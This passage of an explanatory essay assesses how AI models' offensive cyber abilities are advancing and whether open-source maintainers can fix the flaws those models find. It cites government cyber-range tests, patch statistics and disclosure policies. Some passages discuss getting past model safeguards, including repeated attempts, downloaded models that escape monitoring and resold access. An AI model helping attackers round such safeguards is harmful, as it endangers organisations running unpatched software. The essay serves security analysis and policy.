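In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, which imitates an industrial site, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range. GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

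AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and where nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

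Zero Energy addresses part of the objection to the April results because its computers had automatic protection, but there were still no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One important Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the public versions might have refused the task.

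These conditions may explain why GPT-6 Astra took over a "hardened" network in AISI's test but had no success against "fully hardened" targets in Irregular's. The two evaluators also used different targets, and neither result shows how the model would do against a security team that was monitoring for attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's security, titled its response to AISI's result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

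### People without security training

Anthropic claims, in a few sentences, that engineers without security training got working exploits overnight. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried, how many succeeded or which programs they attacked. Engineers at an AI company also know how to set up an agent and recognise a useful result. The account shows that formal security training isn't always necessary to get a working exploit, but not that most people could get one.

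*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes a more independent attempt. Otto is a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop who does not write code. In six hours, Otto used two free AI models to find, test and report a flaw in an add-on for WordPress, the website software. More than 40,000 sites use the add-on. An outside company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

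This is good evidence that a beginner can now find a real flaw, because outsiders checked it and the models were free. But Otto deliberately chose software that was neither abandoned nor as closely studied as Linux, and already knew the security industry from reporting on it. The flaw was also of a familiar type that an attacker can use only with the unwitting help of a logged-in administrator, and Otto didn't break into anyone's website. We also can't tell from one success how many other beginners would have given up after six hours without finding anything.

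Safeguards matter more for beginners than for experts, who have other ways to get what they need. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account first. Anyone running a downloaded model can avoid that monitoring.

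### Attacks so far

OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 was a limited test of how dangerous these models are. By June 2026, sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. But the finished Mythos Preview did much better on harder tests, and the public had GPT-5.5 with its filters on, so people did not all gain the ability that researchers had measured with the filters off. Only two months had passed, and victims may not discover a break-in until long after it happens.

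On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers were fixing far more flaws than before, including over a thousand in the Linux kernel in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws, but the NCSC's Richard Horne expected a sharp rise in incidents in the coming months.

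Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining freely available attack software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The software came from professional security testers. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

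The two November statements don't necessarily conflict, because the attacks in the second relied on old weaknesses. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they were still easy to detect. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

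This supports Grossman's view that attackers prefer weaknesses they already know how to use, but not his expectation that AI would bring no wave of new break-ins. It also fits Ptacek's argument about price. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody thought the organisation worth searching, but an agent can search it very cheaply. The NCSC gave no figures in its warning, so it is unclear how much of the rise is extra attacks and how much is attackers switching to new tools.

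None of these accounts identifies a criminal attack that used a zero-day discovered by a model. Whether an attack qualifies depends partly on definitions, since an agent that finds an unprotected connection at a particular company has discovered a weakness there, even though that type of weakness is old. In August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", the model-hosting company, which suggests that another model was, though a model can exploit a flaw that somebody else discovered.

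An attack of this kind would also be hard to recognise. The tools that the NCSC describes are easy to notice because they try many things quickly. An attacker who used a model only to study source code on their own computer, then broke in by hand, would leave no sign of the model on the victim's computers. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence that there haven't been many such attacks, but only weak evidence that there haven't been a few careful ones.

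### Tracing attacks back to their flaws

The most direct evidence would come from the flaws that attackers use, which the US government lists in a public catalogue. Researchers could compare it with the CVEs that AI companies say their models found, and record when attacks on each flaw began. If attacks started only after the flaw's publication, attackers probably learned about it from the announcement or the fix, and the problem would be slow patching. If they started earlier, somebody else had found the flaw independently, perhaps with another model.

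AI companies could help with those earlier cases. When investigators discover a zero-day attack, each company could search its records for customers who had asked a model to examine the vulnerable code before the attack. The search would miss attackers who used downloaded models, which leave no such records. But if a year of searches found almost no such customers, that would suggest attackers were not using the companies' own models to find zero-days.

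An experiment would show more clearly than further anecdotes how much a model helps beginners exploit flaws. Researchers could recruit people with no security experience, give half of them a model, and ask everyone to attack the same isolated targets with normal protections on. They would need to count people who built a working exploit separately from those who only found a flaw. A third group of trained specialists using the same model would show how much expertise still adds.

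The same approach would work for networks. Skilled attackers, some with a model and some without, could attack copies of a realistic network while a security team tried to stop them. If the team caught both groups equally often, better exploits would matter less than the benchmarks suggest. If the group with the model regularly got through before the team could react, the strong results on undefended networks would be good evidence of the risk to defended ones.

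## Whether fixing keeps up with finding

Many maintainers accept that language models find real flaws, but think there are now too few people to check the reports and fix the code. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, told the organisers of a trial described below that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that fixing depends on how much time maintainers have. Nikos Baxevanis's team at the Ethereum Foundation used AI to search its own software. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that he was surprised by how much more effort went into separating real bugs from convincing false ones than into finding flaws.

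If these maintainers are right, a model that is better at finding flaws does little for users until somebody fixes what it finds. It could leave some users worse off for a while.

### How unfixed flaws and published fixes help attackers

Reporting a flaw doesn't weaken the program, but if one person's model found the flaw, somebody else's may find it too. According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, flaws found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

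This seems to conflict with the security company Echo's test, in which three models had only one of 121 issues in common. Both can be true if enough people are searching. If 100 people search independently and each has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, any two of them will share few finds. But when one of them reports a flaw, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the other 99 has found it too.

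A fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn where to look. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* quotes Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, who says a released patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. Models also make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit. Mythos Preview had the fixes to work from when it took control of Chrome's V8 engine in ExploitBench.

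### From report to repair

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a fix. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude and probably misses some. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much, even at what the company considered a slow pace.

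It also wrote that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with 455 unpatched flaws, unless most of the reports were very recent or the average covers only finished repairs. For example, if ten reports arrive on the same day and maintainers fix one after a week and another after three weeks, the average for finished repairs a month later is two weeks, even if the other eight flaws are still open.

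The latest figures, from 2 November, cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't directly comparable with the May series. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (12%). Maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of the reports. If all 629 patches came in the seven months after the Mythos announcement, maintainers were fixing about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four years.

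The true backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out without a human check, and maintainers will reject some and decide others don't need fixing. The 90-day explanation is weaker now, because anything reported by May had been with maintainers for more than five months. It may still apply to many of the later reports, but Anthropic doesn't break down the total by date.

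### Companies that repair their own code

In the same May update, Anthropic reported that customers had used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic said the patching was fast because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination with whoever reported the flaw.

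The explanation is reasonable, because a company can order its engineers to stop other work to fix a flaw and doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw matters. But Anthropic sells the product and did not publish how many flaws the customers found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. Many of the 2,100 patches may have been for minor flaws, while the 75 were all for high or critical ones.

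Large software makers are also releasing more fixes. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), quoting The Register, reports that Microsoft addressed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, each a record at the time. Oracle addressed 1,449 in one month. But a fix protects customers only once they install it, and The Register says there are now far more fixes than IT departments are set up to handle.

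### The Linux kernel and other projects

The Linux kernel's security team received two or three reports a week about two years ago. According to Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), the number rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, and the extra reports were all worthless AI output. He says the team has received five to ten a day since the beginning of 2026. Most of these are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

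Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, tried the tools himself. The blog post *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) reports that a simple prompt gave him 60 possible problems with suggested fixes. About two-thirds of the patches were right, which is useful, but someone with his knowledge had to pick out the roughly 20 that were wrong.

Duplicate reports also burden maintainers. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that its security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the flaw had been fixed weeks earlier.

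Kernel CVE counts show how much repair work followed. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), on the Russian news site LINUX.ORG.RU, describes a chart that Kroah-Hartman published in August. Releases from 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. Version 7.0 fixed over 1,000, and version 7.2 fixed over 1,500. These are old flaws that developers removed, so the rise doesn't mean that newer versions are less secure. The kernel team also assigns CVE numbers freely, out of caution, and many of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

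Alexei Starovoitov leads work on the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs. By November, according to Torvalds, Starovoitov was saying that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. In the same week Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, said he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated changes had gone from something he saw once a week to half of what he reviews.

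Other projects have similar trouble. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported an estimate by Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some were now getting hundreds at once, often from people who could not answer a maintainer's questions about their reports. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a group that funds open-source security, cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. Unpaid volunteers handle most of the ones in open-source projects.

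### Giving up on secrecy

Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready protects users only if attackers don't already know about it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the maintainer Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Coopersmith adds that the Linux kernel team and the makers of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree.

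The Linux kernel's older rules, set out in its documentation, allowed a delay of up to seven days before publishing a finished fix, or 14 in exceptional cases. The kernel team now treats any flaw found with AI as public from the start. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the rules as of 1 December. The reporter posts the fix openly, without explaining how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and sends the input that triggers it only to the maintainers. A newcomer must wait for a first report to be approved before sending another, and the team will probably drop a report if its author leaves questions unanswered for more than a week.

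Developing a fix in public allows automatic testing and review by more people, but it also shows attackers the changed lines before ordinary users can install the fix. The policy makes sense if most of these flaws really are found by several people within days. If a flaw was hard to find and nobody else had found it, publishing the fix early reveals it to attackers.

### The GitHub and Microsoft trial

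GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried giving maintainers fewer, better reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the trial reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, a Taiwanese news service, 2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem and worked out a fix. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that just reading and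 understanding an ordinary report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

| | Anthropic, high and critical, 22 May | Anthropic, all severities, 2 November | GitHub and Microsoft, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 530 | 5,087 | 99 |
| Fixed | 75 (14%) | 629 (12%) | 55 (56%) |

The trial's higher rate is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. All six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time for repairs than most. Each received about 16 reports. Anthropic also sends suggested patches with many of its reports. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a reason to publicise a success.

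Checking reports this carefully takes a lot of labour. The researchers spent about two days on each project. That is about one hour of labour per report sent if one researcher worked on each project, or about seven hours if all seven worked together. Anthropic had about 31,600 unreviewed candidates in November. One person working full-time would need more than 17 years to check them at one hour each, or more than 120 years at seven hours each.

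### The opt-in scanner and the OpenSSF guide

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, skips the human check for projects whose maintainers apply to join. Anthropic selects projects using criteria similar to those of Google's OSS-Fuzz. It favours established projects that many others depend on or that process data from strangers, and it usually turns away new ones. The German site KIberblick's *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026) objects that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to maintainers, and that it helps them only if they have time to do it.

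The objection is fair, but the alternative for a willing project is to wait while real flaws sit in Anthropic's queue. Some projects can use the reports. curl's maintainers dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems from their first scan within two weeks, though their lead developer works on the project full time. A project with one volunteer might do better not to take part.

In August Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, part of it for making and automating repairs. The fund consists of Claude credits, so it pays for more computing but not directly for maintainers' hours. How much that helps depends on whether models can do the repairs. Stenberg found a few of the scanner's suggested patches for curl almost exactly right, but writes that a person more often had to work through a long report and write the fix.

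On 20 October, OpenSSF (2026) released a free guide for developers on finding and fixing flaws with AI. It recommends finding suspected flaws in one step and checking them in another, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones. It also warns developers never to trust AI patches blindly, since these often fix a symptom but not the cause, break something nearby or add a new weakness. Automated tests and a second person should check every patch before anyone adds it to the program. This advice is sensible, but following it means that faster patch writing will also create more reviewing work.

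### Who gains, defenders or attackers

When attackers discover a flaw, a computer is safe from it only if defenders have found it too, developers have fixed it, and the computer's owner has installed the fix. If defenders find 60% of such flaws, developers fix 80% of those, and owners install 70% of the fixes, the computer is safe from about 34% of the flaws attackers discover. A better model that helped defenders find 90% would raise that share to about 50%. But if developers fixed only 12% of the flaws defenders found, the same improvement would raise the share from about 5% to under 8%.

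Scanning first therefore helps defenders only if they use the time to fix what they find. Mozilla did this with Firefox before most people had access to a model like Mythos. Many volunteer projects got a list of flaws from their head start but still had not fixed them months later.

How quickly fixes reach users matters just as much. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because AI was finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). If fixes become public at a steady rate and wait for the next update, attackers have about a week on average to study each one before users can install it. Urgent fixes can go out sooner. Many users install updates long after they are released.

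The Register says in the same November article that attackers are increasingly targeting flaws found by AI. This need not conflict with the statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were using nothing new, because a flaw a model found in June is an old, public flaw by October. Either way, most victims would be organisations that had not installed a fix.

This process only makes machines that nobody updates less safe, because attackers can learn from each published fix about another flaw that will stay open on them. The owners can disconnect these machines, restrict access to them or replace them, but more scanning by defenders will not protect them. This is why Ptacek worries about equipment in hospitals and regional banks. Nobody has a good count of these devices.

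Repairs are more urgent if attackers and defenders often find the same flaws. The kernel team's duplicates suggest that they do for easy flaws, which would make any delay in fixing those dangerous. Echo's test suggests that they seldom do for the rest, which would make it safer for those repairs to wait.

### Access after April 2026

Anthropic's limited release was meant to let defenders scan first. The best argument for it was that patches would come too late if criminals got the tool on the same day as defenders. The arguments against it were that one company chose who to protect, and that some maintainers, such as curl's, had to wait for access. Anthropic also gave the tool mainly to organisations with many engineers, though these were the ones most able to make repairs.

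Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale in June with safeguards that block what Anthropic calls dual-use cyber work, which serves both attack and defence. Ordinary developers can benefit from a stronger model, and the safeguards make attacks harder for beginners. But a defender who wants to confirm that a flaw is real may need to make the same request as an attacker, and the safeguards can refuse both. Skilled attackers can use a downloaded model that has no such safeguards.

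In August, Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access because a customer can't steer the model towards building an exploit. The restriction helps, but a list of unfixed flaws is already useful to an attacker. The service is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into an account, and the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic confirms ownership.

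Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic began offering this for its less powerful models in the spring and extended it to Mythos-class models in the autumn. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in May OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for security research. Vetting gives testers the abilities they need and leaves a record of who used them. But it favours people with an employer and credentials over the volunteers who maintain much of the software. An approved customer's account can also still be stolen or resold.

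These arguments leave out part of the problem for maintainers who are short of time. Wider access means more people searching for flaws, which sends more reports and more duplicates to the same few maintainers. Requiring people with access to check each flaw and supply a tested fix would help them more.

### Measurements that would settle it

Anthropic and other large reporters could publish six dates for every flaw: when somebody found it, when the maintainer heard about it, when a fix appeared in the code, when a release included the fix, when half of users had installed that release, and when the first known attack occurred. The statistics would have to include unfixed flaws and their ages, because an average of only the fixed ones would make fixing look faster than it is. If the number of serious unfixed flaws older than 90 days fell from month to month while searching continued, fixing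 would be catching up.

The kernel team could measure how often a second person reports the same flaw while the first report is still open. A high rate for serious flaws would support publishing fixes immediately, and a low rate would support keeping some fixes private for longer.

An experiment could test which kind of help works. Researchers could randomly assign 200 similar, willing open-source projects to four groups. One would receive raw findings, another would receive checked reports with tested fixes, a third would receive raw findings and money to pay a maintainer, and the last would carry on as before. After six months, independent reviewers would count the serious flaws for which each group had released fixes, and check whether those fixes had introduced new flaws. If the projects with paid maintainers did as well as those with checked reports, maintainers would be short of time,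 and money could fix that. If neither group did much better than the projects with only raw findings, the maintainers would be wrong about where the bottleneck is.
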